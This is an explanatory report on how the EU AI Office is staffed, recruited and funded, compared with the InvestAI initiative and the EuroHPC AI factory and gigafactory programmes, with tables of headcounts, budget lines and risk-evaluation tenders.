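# EU AI Office resourcing compared with InvestAI and the AI gigafactories

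## What are the AI Office, InvestAI, the AI factories and the AI gigafactories?

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that implements the AI Act at EU level. Under this 2024 law, the Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. InvestAI is an initiative launched in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI. AI factories are publicly backed supercomputing centres with support services for companies and researchers. The planned AI gigafactories, none of which exists yet, would be much larger and mostly privately financed.

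The Office's staff of about 140 cannot yet be meaningfully compared with InvestAI's €200 billion. Staff and euros are different units, much of the Office works on promoting AI, and most of the €200 billion was never going to come from the EU budget.

### The AI Office

The Commission created the Office on 24 January 2024, before the AI Act became law, so that preparations could begin early. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). A directorate-general is the Commission's equivalent of a government department. DG CNECT's staff "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies, according to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page.

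The Office is not an independent agency. It follows DG CNECT's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. A footnote to the decision specifies that it is not a "European Office" in the sense of the Financial Regulation, the law on how the EU spends its budget. When the Office investigates a company, it helps to prepare the case, and the Commission takes the decision. The Office has no budget of its own and relies on DG CNECT's staff and funding from an existing EU programme.

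The Commission created the AI Office by converting DG CNECT's existing AI directorate, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024). Kroet (2024), reporting for Euronews on the announcement of 29 May 2024, also called it a restructuring. Lucilla Sioli, until then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became head of the Office, and the new structure took effect on 16 June.

The Office began with five units and now has six. CDE Almería's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* reproduces the Commission's account of what the original five do:

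- Regulation and Compliance works with national authorities so that the AI Act applies in the same way across the EU. It also contributes to investigations and administers sanctions.
- AI Safety, numbered A3, identifies the systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models (roughly, the risks of serious harm on a large scale), along with ways to reduce those risks and to test for them.
- Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and development. It coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to get European generative models built and put to use in industry.
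- AI for Societal Good runs international projects in areas such as weather modelling, cancer diagnosis and digital twins (computer replicas of real places or objects) for reconstruction.
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination oversees the EU's AI strategy, tracks investment and encourages companies to adopt AI, partly by helping to set up the AI factories. It also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new systems under a regulator's eye.

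The sixth unit, AI in Health and Life Sciences, handles policy and investment in areas such as genomic data, medical imaging and "virtual human twins". Its head joined the unit in 2019, according to *Saila Rinne* (2025), a biography from IHI, the EU's health research partnership. That was five years before the Office existed, so the unit seems to have moved in from elsewhere in DG CNECT rather than grown out of work on the AI Act. A lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs complete the structure.

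Two of the six units do most of the supervisory work. The others mostly fund, promote or coordinate AI. That count is rough, since Regulation and Compliance also deals with parts of the AI Act that have little to do with the most capable models, such as the bans on certain uses of AI.

Under its founding decision, the AI Office must both investigate infringements of the AI Act and "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems". One director, Lucilla Sioli, is responsible for implementing the Act as well as for the EU's AI strategy and its research and innovation activities, according to IHI's *Lucilla Sioli*. The Office also coordinates the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's April 2025 programme for catching up in AI. According to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, that plan includes the AI factories, the gigafactories and InvestAI. The Office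 is therefore both the supervisor whose resources are in question and a coordinator of the investment drive.

For that reason, not all of its staff work on safety. In mid-2026 the Commission reported more than 140 staff, of whom a little over 40 worked in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July the Associated Press reported that the Office was adding 38 people (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, ABC News, 2026). The hiring was timed to the Office's new power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it gained on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

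### InvestAI

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The initiative's target is €200 billion of AI investment, of which €20 billion is meant to go through a new European fund for gigafactories (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025).

"InvestAI" can mean either €50 billion or the whole €200 billion, depending on who is using the name. Proto Thema's *The EU aims to mobilize €200 billion in AI investments* (2025) reports that von der Leyen said in her speech that InvestAI added €50 billion, raising the total to €200 billion. The rest built on the European AI Champions Initiative, an effort led by private industry.

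The Commission described a layered fund for the gigafactories, in which investors hold shares with different levels of risk and return. In a typical layered fund, a public investor takes the first losses, which makes the other shares safe enough for banks and pension funds. The Commission used the word "derisk" for the EU budget's role. It said the initial EU contribution to the new fund would come from three existing programmes: Horizon Europe (research), the Digital Europe Programme (digital technology) and InvestEU (mainly investment guarantees). OECD's *InvestAI* (2026), an entry in the organisation's catalogue of AI policies, describes the same design.

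Von der Leyen called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Like CERN, the partnership aims to share equipment too costly for most users to buy, but governments pay for CERN, while private investors are to pay for most of the gigafactories.

### EuroHPC, the AI factories and the AI gigafactories

Both kinds of centre come under the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). A joint undertaking is a body that the EU sets up with partners to run a shared programme. EuroHPC JU (2026) describes itself as a legal and funding entity, created in 2018, through which the EU and participating countries pool resources for supercomputing. It is therefore a legal entity in its own right, unlike the AI Office. Its most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC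 supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

EuroHPC began as a supplier of scientific computing. On 17 June 2024 the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on EU law, added AI factories to EuroHPC's mandate (EuroHPC JU, 2024). Under Council Regulation 2024/1732, an AI factory consists of a supercomputer designed primarily for training AI models, or a section of a supercomputer set aside for AI, together with a data centre, dedicated access and support services. It should also attract people with the skills to use the machine. Neither AI factories nor AI gigafactories make chips. An AI factory can be a new installation or an extension of an existing one, so the number of factories is a poor measure of computing power. By July 2026 there were 19 AI factories, plus 13 smaller linked sites called antennas.

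The first difference between a gigafactory and an AI factory is size. When the Commission proposed adding gigafactories to EuroHPC's mandate in July 2025, a gigafactory was to have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The eventual tender was for four medium sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, according to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) by Open Future, a digital policy think tank. These sizes are three to four times that of the largest AI factory, which matches the definition in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The thresholds are measured in H100-equivalents, each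 equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a site with newer and faster chips can reach them with fewer chips.

AI factories and gigafactories differ more in ownership than in size. For an AI factory, public bodies buy the supercomputer and decide who may use it. A consortium of companies and investors, possibly with public partners, builds, owns and operates a gigafactory. EuroHPC and the participating states then buy computing time there. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) uses the term "anchor customer", meaning a large, dependable buyer whose early order persuades others to invest. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's phrase "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" and cites the Commission's estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site. That cost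 helps explain why the Commission wanted private partners.

AI factories and gigafactories overlap in purpose but differ in scale and in who runs the business. AI factories give start-ups, smaller companies and researchers access to supercomputers, with free help in using them. The Commission first presented gigafactories as places to train the most complex and very large models. The 2026 call adds fine-tuning (adapting a trained model to a particular use) and inference (running a trained model for its users), and it also lists start-ups and smaller companies as customers.

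The number of planned gigafactories has also changed, from four at the launch of InvestAI to "up to 5" in the AI Continent Action Plan and up to seven in the tender. EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and to have the gigafactories running within 18 months. It has since postponed one of the two tender deadlines to February 2027 to give governments time to finish their budget procedures.

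### How public money becomes a headline figure

The EU plans its spending in seven-year blocks called Multiannual Financial Frameworks (MFFs). The current one covers 2021–2027 and the next covers 2028–2034. EuroHPC states that most of the public money for gigafactories will come from the next MFF (its announcement misprints the years as 2028–2035), so the dates below matter as much as the amounts.

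A hypothetical computing centre costs €100 million. In 2027 the EU signs a contract to grant it €10 million. The host country adds €10 million and private investors put in €80 million.

When the EU signs in 2027, it records a commitment of €10 million, a legal duty to pay that amount if the centre meets the conditions. It then transfers the cash in payments as the work proceeds, say €2 million a year from 2028 to 2032. The EU's 2027 accounts would show €10 million committed and nothing paid, and its 2028 accounts would show €2 million paid and nothing committed. Each figure is correct, but it would be a mistake to compare one project's commitments with another's payments.

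The timing of payments can also change the total. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the tender, describes two forms of support: an upfront contribution to the cost of the computers, and off-take, a promise to buy computing time over about five years. Off-take payments total more because they include the cost of the capital the consortium must raise in the meantime. The same document shows that even a binding national commitment can be a maximum ("up to €X million"), with the government paying nothing if no site in that country wins.

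Suppose that the EU gives the invented centre a guarantee instead of a grant. A public bank lends the centre €40 million, private investors supply €60 million, and the EU promises to cover the first €10 million of any loss on the loan. The EU sets aside €4 million in case it has to pay. If the centre repays the bank, the EU gets its €4 million back and has spent nothing. If the centre fails, the EU may owe the full €10 million. When the guarantee is announced, nobody knows where between nothing and €10 million its final cost will fall, whereas a €10 million grant has a fixed cost.

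With either the grant or the guarantee, the EU can say in a press release that it has "mobilised €100 million". That is ten times the EU's grant, or twenty-five times the €4 million set aside for the guarantee. The claim is honest so long as readers understand that the total includes everyone's money. It also rests on the assumptions that the private investors will invest and that they would not have built the centre anyway. The second assumption is very hard to check, even afterwards.

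The forecast ratio of private to public investment can differ fivefold between two programmes with the same public sponsors. According to the February 2025 launch announcement, €10 billion of EU and national support for AI factories would "unlock over ten times more private investment". For the gigafactories, Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money, a ratio of two to one. Open Future puts the EU's firm commitment within that €30 billion at around €1 billion.

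### Chronology, January 2024 to December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The dates below cover the AI Office and the investment programmes around it. They include the Apply AI Strategy, which promotes the use of AI in industry, and the "AI omnibus", a set of amendments to the AI Act, both from the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) is the legal basis for the gigafactories.

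| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | Commission establishes the AI Office | European Commission |
| 24 January 2024 | Commission proposes adding AI factories to EuroHPC's mandate | EuroHPC JU |
| 21 February 2024 | Decision establishing the AI Office enters into force | European Commission |
| 29 May 2024 | Commission announces the Office's structure | Kroet |
| 16 June 2024 | The new structure takes effect | Kroet |
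| 17 June 2024 | Council adopts the AI factories amendment | EuroHPC JU |
| December 2024 | Commission announces the first seven AI factories | European Commission |
| 11 February 2025 | Von der Leyen launches InvestAI | European Commission |
| April 2025 | Commission launches the AI Continent Action Plan | European Commission |
| 15 July 2025 | Commission proposes adding gigafactories to EuroHPC's mandate | Council of the EU |
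| October 2025 | Commission launches the Apply AI Strategy | European Commission |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the AI omnibus | European Commission |
| 16 January 2026 | Council adopts the gigafactory regulation | Council of the EU |
| 20 January 2026 | EuroHPC's wider mandate takes effect | EuroHPC JU |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach political agreement on the AI omnibus | European Commission |
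| 30 July 2026 | EuroHPC opens the gigafactory tender | EuroHPC JU |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin | Mätzler |
| 24 August 2026 | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | Mätzler |
| 5 November 2026 | EuroHPC announces a new Lot 1 deadline, 4 February 2027 | EuroHPC JU |
| 3 December 2026 | Deadline for Lot 2 of the gigafactory tender | EuroHPC JU |

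## How many people work at the AI Office, and how many on the safety of general-purpose models?

The AI Office has a little over 140 staff, of whom about 40 work in the AI safety unit. About 30 to 35 others work in the Regulation and Compliance unit (A2), which shares the supervisory work. The Commission expects to recruit about 40 more people in 2027, mainly for these two units, if the budget allows.

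These figures are rough. The Commission tends to give its totals as "more than" a round number and has left an old total on its website for months. Counts of the safety unit from the summer and autumn of 2026 range from 36 people to over 40.

### Total staff, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the plan was for about 100 staff. By the end of May the plan had grown to more than 140, and Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Office would have that many when it began work on 16 June. The Office probably had fewer than 140 people that June, even counting staff from the directorate it replaced, because a year later data.europa.eu put the team at more than 100 "experts". "Experts" may exclude assistants and other support staff, so the gap could have been smaller than 40. Still, the May 2024 figure looks like the Commission's target rather than a headcount.

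The next total, more than 125, dates from 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported it that autumn. The European Commission still gave the same number on its web page about the Office in May 2026, so the page was more than six months out of date.

Transformer also reported that the Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of 2025, which would have brought it to about 160. It seems to have fallen well short. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. She was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish member, who had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. His question followed revelations about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

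On these numbers, the Office grew by about 15 people over a period a few months longer than the one in which it had planned to add 35. Both totals are minimums, so the true increase could be somewhat larger or smaller. Departures may explain part of the shortfall. Transformer reported that at least two people left the Office during 2025 for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The Office took about two years to reach the size that the Commission had announced for its first day.

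Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November 2025, in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, that the Office wanted 53 more people to take on more centralised enforcement of the AI Act and run a regulatory sandbox. It is unclear how far these 53 overlap with the 35 planned for 2025 or the roughly 40 expected in 2027, so adding the three figures could count some posts twice.

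### The safety unit and the regulation unit

In an answer quoted by Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had "over 40" people. A few weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36. Around the start of August, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety and regulation units together had 71.

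Nobody seems to have published a separate figure for the regulation unit, but subtraction gives an estimate:

- If the safety unit has 41 people, the smallest number that counts as "over 40", the regulation unit has 30.
- If the safety unit has 36 people, the regulation unit has 35.

The range is uncertain because the counts behind it come from different weeks and may not all treat trainees, officials on loan from national governments or new hires the same way. "Over 40" also has no upper limit. If it meant 45, the regulation unit would have only 26 people.

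The figure of about 40 for the safety unit is better supported than the lower one. Virkkunen gave the higher figure in a formal answer to a member of parliament. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a later New York Times article, published on 27 September, that gave a similar count of about 40. The lower figure could still have been right on the day of the count, since a unit this small changes noticeably when four or five people join or leave.

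Together the two units make up about half of the Office, which leaves around 70 people for the other four units, the management and the advisers. An opinion piece in European Business Review objected in December 2024 that the staff total covered much more than work on the AI Act.

Besides the safety unit, some of the regulation unit's lawyers also work on general-purpose models, for instance when the Office investigates a company, but their unit has other duties under the AI Act. The number of people who spend most of their time on general-purpose models is therefore probably between 40 and 71. For the technical work of testing models and assessing their risks, 40 is closer to a maximum.

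Not everyone in the safety unit is a technical specialist either. Virkkunen told Müller that the majority had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which could mean as few as about 21 people. Cybersecurity expertise is useful for judging whether a model could help attackers break into computer systems, but less so for judging whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, which the unit also has to assess.

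The Office can also call on people outside its headcount. According to Politis, the Commission's supervision is supported by a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began in August 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports DG CNECT. These people can advise, but the Office cannot assign them to a case full time as it can its own staff.

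### The posts planned for 2027

DG CNECT estimates that there will be "approximately 40 job opportunities" in 2027, all dedicated to enforcing the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for candidates that closed on 8 September 2026. The posts are primarily for the regulation and safety units, but the call gives no separate figure for each.

These jobs are unfilled and not guaranteed. They depend on the EU's 2027 budget and also on its 2028–2034 budget, because a one-year contract that starts during 2027 will normally run into 2028. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, or to change how the posts are allocated.

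The 38 new staff in the Associated Press's July report, which Fortune (2026) also carried, may well be meant for these same jobs. The numbers are close, and the Commission was advertising its 40 or so posts at the time. Nothing confirms the overlap, but adding the two figures to get 78 new staff would very likely count the same jobs twice.

If the Commission fills all 40 posts in the two units and nobody leaves, their combined staff will rise from 71 to about 111. That is fewer than the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

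The table below separates people in place from plans and posts.

| Date | Number | What it covers | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2024 | More than 140 | Whole Office | Plan | Law Society Gazette |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Whole Office ("experts") | People in place | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | People in place | Transformer |
| Autumn 2025 | 35 more by the end of the year | Whole Office | Plan | Transformer |
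| November 2025 | 53 more | Centralised enforcement and the sandbox | Plan | Bertuzzi |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office | People in place | Pisonero Hernández |
| June 2026 | Over 40 | AI safety unit | People in place | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | AI safety unit | People in place | Stan |
| Around 1 August 2026 | 71 | Safety and regulation units | People in place | Politis |
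| 27 September 2026 | About 40 | AI safety unit | People in place | Uuk |
| During 2027 | About 40 more | Mainly the safety and regulation units | Posts, if the budget allows | European Commission |

### Contracts and backgrounds

The Commission does not seem to have published how many of the AI Office's 140 or so people are permanent officials and how many are temporary or contract agents, its two kinds of non-permanent staff. Temporary agents fill vacant positions for a set time or do highly specialised work. Contract agents' tasks include adding capacity in specialised fields that have too few officials. On the staff's backgrounds, the Commission says only that they include technology specialists, administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists.

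In March 2024 the Commission advertised for AI technology specialists to work at the AI Office as contract agents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the AI Act. Transformer reports that two rounds of hiring, in March and July of that year, brought in 27 technology specialists. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller joined from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

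All of the posts planned for 2027 are for contract agents. The call has four profiles:

- Technology specialists test models and help to investigate companies. The call lists ten kinds, including experts in AI safety, the security of AI systems, computing infrastructure and forecasting.
- Legal officers work on investigations, guidelines and secondary legislation.
- Operations specialists keep track of the companies under supervision, the correspondence with them and the deadlines.
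- Paralegals manage case files and do legal research.

The first three are in function group IV, which requires a university education. Paralegals are in function group III, which requires only a diploma from shorter post-secondary studies. Some of the 40 new people will therefore be support staff, and the call sets no quota for technical specialists.

### How the Commission recruits

A separate vacancy, for a legal officer in the regulation unit, sets out the procedure in more detail. The European Commission's *MAKE A DIFFERENCE* (2026) and the call for 2027 together give the following steps for a contract agent:

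1. The candidate registers in a database run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), the EU's recruitment body, and separately tells the AI Office that they are interested.
2. When a job becomes available, the unit searches the applications for suitable people.
3. Candidates who have not yet passed EPSO's multiple-choice test for their function group may have to sit it. They cannot start work without it.
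4. A panel interviews the strongest candidates, in English and possibly in a second official language.
5. The chosen candidate provides documents to support the application and has a medical check.
6. The new employee starts on a one-year contract. In function group IV, the first nine months are probation.

The Commission does not have to offer a job to candidates it invites to a test or an interview. For the legal officer post, it notifies only the candidates it selects for interview.

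The Commission can renew the contract up to a total of six years. Contract agents in EU "offices" and agencies can sometimes get permanent contracts, but the AI Office is not a separate body of that kind and advertises only fixed-term contracts. A specialist who joins in 2027 will therefore have to leave or find another type of post by 2033, just as they have become experienced in supervising the companies.

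Permanent officials normally enter through a competition. The Dutch foreign ministry's notice *ICT selectieprocedure (AD8) voor AI en cybersecurity experts bij de EU* (2026) describes one for experienced AI and cybersecurity specialists, which was open until 13 October 2026. Candidates take verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning tests, a multiple-choice test of their specialist knowledge and a writing test. In EU competitions, successful candidates go on a reserve list from which the institutions can recruit, but a place on the list is not a job offer. This competition is for the EU institutions generally, so it does not show how many permanent specialists the AI Office will get.

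### Why hiring has been slow

The clearest evidence of delay is the first call, for technology specialists, which closed on 27 March 2024. More than eight months later, on 12 December, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described those positions as still "undergoing recruitment". The same notice opened the Office's first calls for legal and policy officers, four months after the AI Act entered into force.

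Risto Uuk told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Uuk is head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks and, as the article discloses, is a donor to Transformer's publisher. Public employers often lose candidates this way, but the problem is probably worse with AI specialists, who have many other offers.

Pay is another obstacle. Transformer found salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job advertisements, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. The Commission sets a contract agent's grade, and the step within it, according to previous experience, and adds allowances, for example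 for people who have moved from abroad or have families. Staff also pay little tax, because their salaries are subject to an EU tax instead of a national one.

András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the rigid pay scales leave little room to compete. AISI is a fairer comparison than the AI companies, which may be too high a standard because no public body can match their pay. AISI recruits for similar technical work and has been able to pay more than normal civil service rates. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical.

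AISI also considers people of nearly all nationalities for many of its technical jobs, whereas the AI Office may recruit only EU citizens. Applicants to the Office also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI researchers, including British ones. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said the pool of AI specialists with European nationality was very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities such as London and Paris rather than Brussels.

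Transformer also blames pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, but the evidence for this is weaker. The legal officer vacancy encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but states that selection is on merit and no posts are reserved. Baneth also doubted that there was a fixed requirement and thought an unspoken political preference more likely. Such a preference could slow the choice between two good candidates, but it probably matters less than the citizenship rule or the pay.

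The timetable for 2027 leaves room for similar delays. The call for the new enforcement staff closed five weeks after the Office's enforcement powers began. Somebody who applied on the last day will have waited almost four months if they start in January 2027, and fifteen months if they start in December, when the Office will have been enforcing the rules for well over a year.

### The scientific adviser and the head of the safety unit

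Lucilla Sioli has led the Office since its launch, but the senior posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the AI safety unit stayed empty long after that. The lead scientific adviser is supposed to ensure the scientific quality of the Office's model evaluations, according to the law firm CMS.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, complained that both posts were still vacant more than 100 days after the Office's set-up began. It contrasted this with the American AI safety institute, which had hired the prominent researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within about three months. Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024. In autumn 2025, Transformer found that the Commission had still filled neither post, although the rules for general-purpose models had applied since August.

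By the start of August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, as "chief scientific adviser", according to Politis. This is presumably the same post under a slightly different name. The exact date of his appointment is unclear, but the post was empty for at least fifteen months after the Office began work.

It is also unclear whether the safety unit now has a permanent head. Politis' account of the preparations for enforcement names Abate but mentions nobody in charge of the unit.

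## What does the AI Office cost, and who pays?

The AI Office has no published budget of its own, so its cost has to be estimated from staff numbers, standard employment costs and contracts. On that basis, the AI safety unit costs roughly €9 million a year, with a plausible range of €7 million to €13 million. The money comes from the EU budget. AI companies pay no supervision fee, whereas the largest online platforms pay the Commission tens of millions of euros a year under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

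### Where the costs sit in the EU budget

The AI Office's costs fall under two of the EU budget's numbered headings, each of which is divided into budget lines. Heading 7 covers the EU's administration, including officials' salaries. Heading 1 includes the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for most of the extra staff hired for the AI Act. The table follows the budget lines listed in the financial statement attached to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal to amend the AI Act.

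| Type of cost | Heading | Budget line |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and temporary agents | 7, administration | 20 01 02 01 |
| Other administrative costs | 7, administration | 20 02 06 |
| Contract agents and seconded national experts | 1, Digital Europe | 02 01 30 01, programme support |
| AI activities, with a small share earmarked for the Office | 1, Digital Europe | 02 04 03, artificial intelligence |

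These budget lines also fund things unrelated to the Office, so no figure in the EU budget shows what the Office costs.

### From 10 staff to 100

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected national authorities to enforce the law and gave itself only a small coordinating role. It estimated that the EU institutions would need a total of 10 officials and temporary staff, including those at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the institutions' own use of personal data.

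The AI Act that negotiators agreed in December 2023 gave the Commission far more to do. On 9 January 2024, the Commission sent Parliament and the Council a revised financial statement for 2024–2027. The new estimate was 100 staff from 2025, 20 in permanent posts and 80 external, according to the European Commission's *Draft Amending Budget No 1 to the General Budget 2024* (2024). At the Commission's standard costs for 2025, this staff would cost about €15 million a year.

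The Commission's estimate of 100 posts was for implementing the AI Act, so it is a better measure for supervision than the Office's total of about 140, which includes people who promote AI. In August 2026 the safety and regulation units together had 71 people. Some staff elsewhere in the Office also work on the Act, so the shortfall may be smaller than 29. Still, the Commission seems to have had fewer than 100 people working on the Act more than a year after it expected to reach that number.

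Since 2021 the Commission had followed a policy of "stable staffing", meeting new needs by moving existing staff. It said it could move 20 officials to the AI Act but could not find 100 people without damaging other work. Heading 7 had no room for more, so the Commission proposed to pay the 80 external staff, and the Office's IT costs, from Digital Europe.

Kroet reported on 1 February 2024, citing meeting minutes, that several national governments had already questioned using a reshuffled Digital Europe budget to finance the Office. Digital Europe was designed for projects in areas such as cybersecurity and supercomputing.

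The Commission went ahead by changing the explanatory remarks on one budget line so that it could pay for recruitment. The amending budget added nothing to heading 1, so spending on the Office's external staff reduced what Digital Europe could spend on other things.

Parliament approved the change on 25 April 2024 by 465 votes to 53. But members accepted the arrangement "only as a temporary fix" and wanted a permanent solution under heading 7 after 2027, according to *Amending budget 1/2024*, an entry in Parltrack's database of parliamentary procedures.

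Digital Europe is also one of the three programmes from which the Commission planned to take the first EU contribution to the gigafactory fund, so the supervisors' salaries and part of the investment drive draw on the same programme. Staff spending is too small to limit the investment much. The greater risk is to the Office, because its external staff depend on a programme that ends with the current seven-year budget.

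### The Digital Omnibus: 53 posts, of which 38 are new

The November 2025 omnibus proposal would give the Office more AI systems to supervise and an EU-level regulatory sandbox to run. The European Commission estimated that this work would need 53 full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person working full time for a year. It gave the following costs, in millions of euros of commitments:

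| | 2026 | 2027 | After 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials and related costs (heading 7) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| External staff and related costs (Digital Europe support) | 2.64 | 6.28 | 7.28 |
| AI activities (Digital Europe) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 4.11 | 7.75 | 8.25 |

The last column appears to be a yearly amount. The 2026 total is lower mainly because the Commission budgeted for only six months of external staff work that year.

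Only 38 of the 53 FTEs are new. The Office planned to cover the other 15 by moving people from existing tasks:

- five officials
- five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise
- three contract agents to set up and run the sandbox
- two people to manage IT tools.

The 53 "more" people reported in November 2025 therefore included 15 who already worked there. The other 38 are probably the new staff that the Associated Press reported in July 2026.

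The costs in the table cover all 53 people. If 15 of them would have been on the payroll anyway, the only extra salaries are those of the 38 external employees. The Commission budgeted about €101,000 a year for each external employee, so the 38 would add about €3.8 million in a full year.

Even that money would come from the existing EU budget. The Commission planned to take the 2026 amount from Digital Europe's administrative funds and the 2027 amount from the programme's AI line, so in 2027 a few million euros would move from promoting AI to supervising it. The Commission justified using Digital Europe by saying that the omnibus serves one of the programme's aims, "accelerating AI development and deployment in Europe". It also pointed out that national governments would save money, since their authorities would no longer supervise the systems that the Office takes over.

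These estimates come from the proposal, which predates the text negotiators agreed in May 2026. A financial statement does not set money aside, and the Commission can revise it, as it did for the AI Act. The 2027 amount also had to go through that year's budget procedure. The Commission budgeted for half a year of external staff in 2026 but advertised the jobs for 2027, so the timetable seems to have slipped already.

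### Outside contracts for evaluating risks

The Office also buys expertise. Its main purchase for model safety is a tender in six parts, or "lots", that organisations could bid for separately. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total at €9.08 million when the tender was announced in spring 2025. The breakdown below comes from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who works in EU procurement support. The yearly figures assume every contract lasts three years.

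| Lot | Subject | Tender value (€ million) | Per year (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Loss of human control over AI | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 | 0.36 |
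| | Total | 9.08 | 3.03 |

These are the values in the tender, and the winning bids may have been lower. A July 2025 listing on a Romanian tender website, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives a higher total of €9.33 million, a difference of less than €0.1 million a year. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, the money comes from Digital Europe.

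The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets out broadly the same work for the contractor on each of the first five lots. The contractor holds workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause serious harm and at what point the risk becomes too high. It then builds new tests that only the Commission can see, which matters because a developer could train a model to do well on a public test. The contractor also adapts existing public tests, writes a standard procedure for assessing risk and briefs the Office regularly on new models and incidents.

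More complex evaluations are available on demand. They include red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task.

At least two lead contractors have announced their contracts. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the work on lot 1 for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on lot 4.

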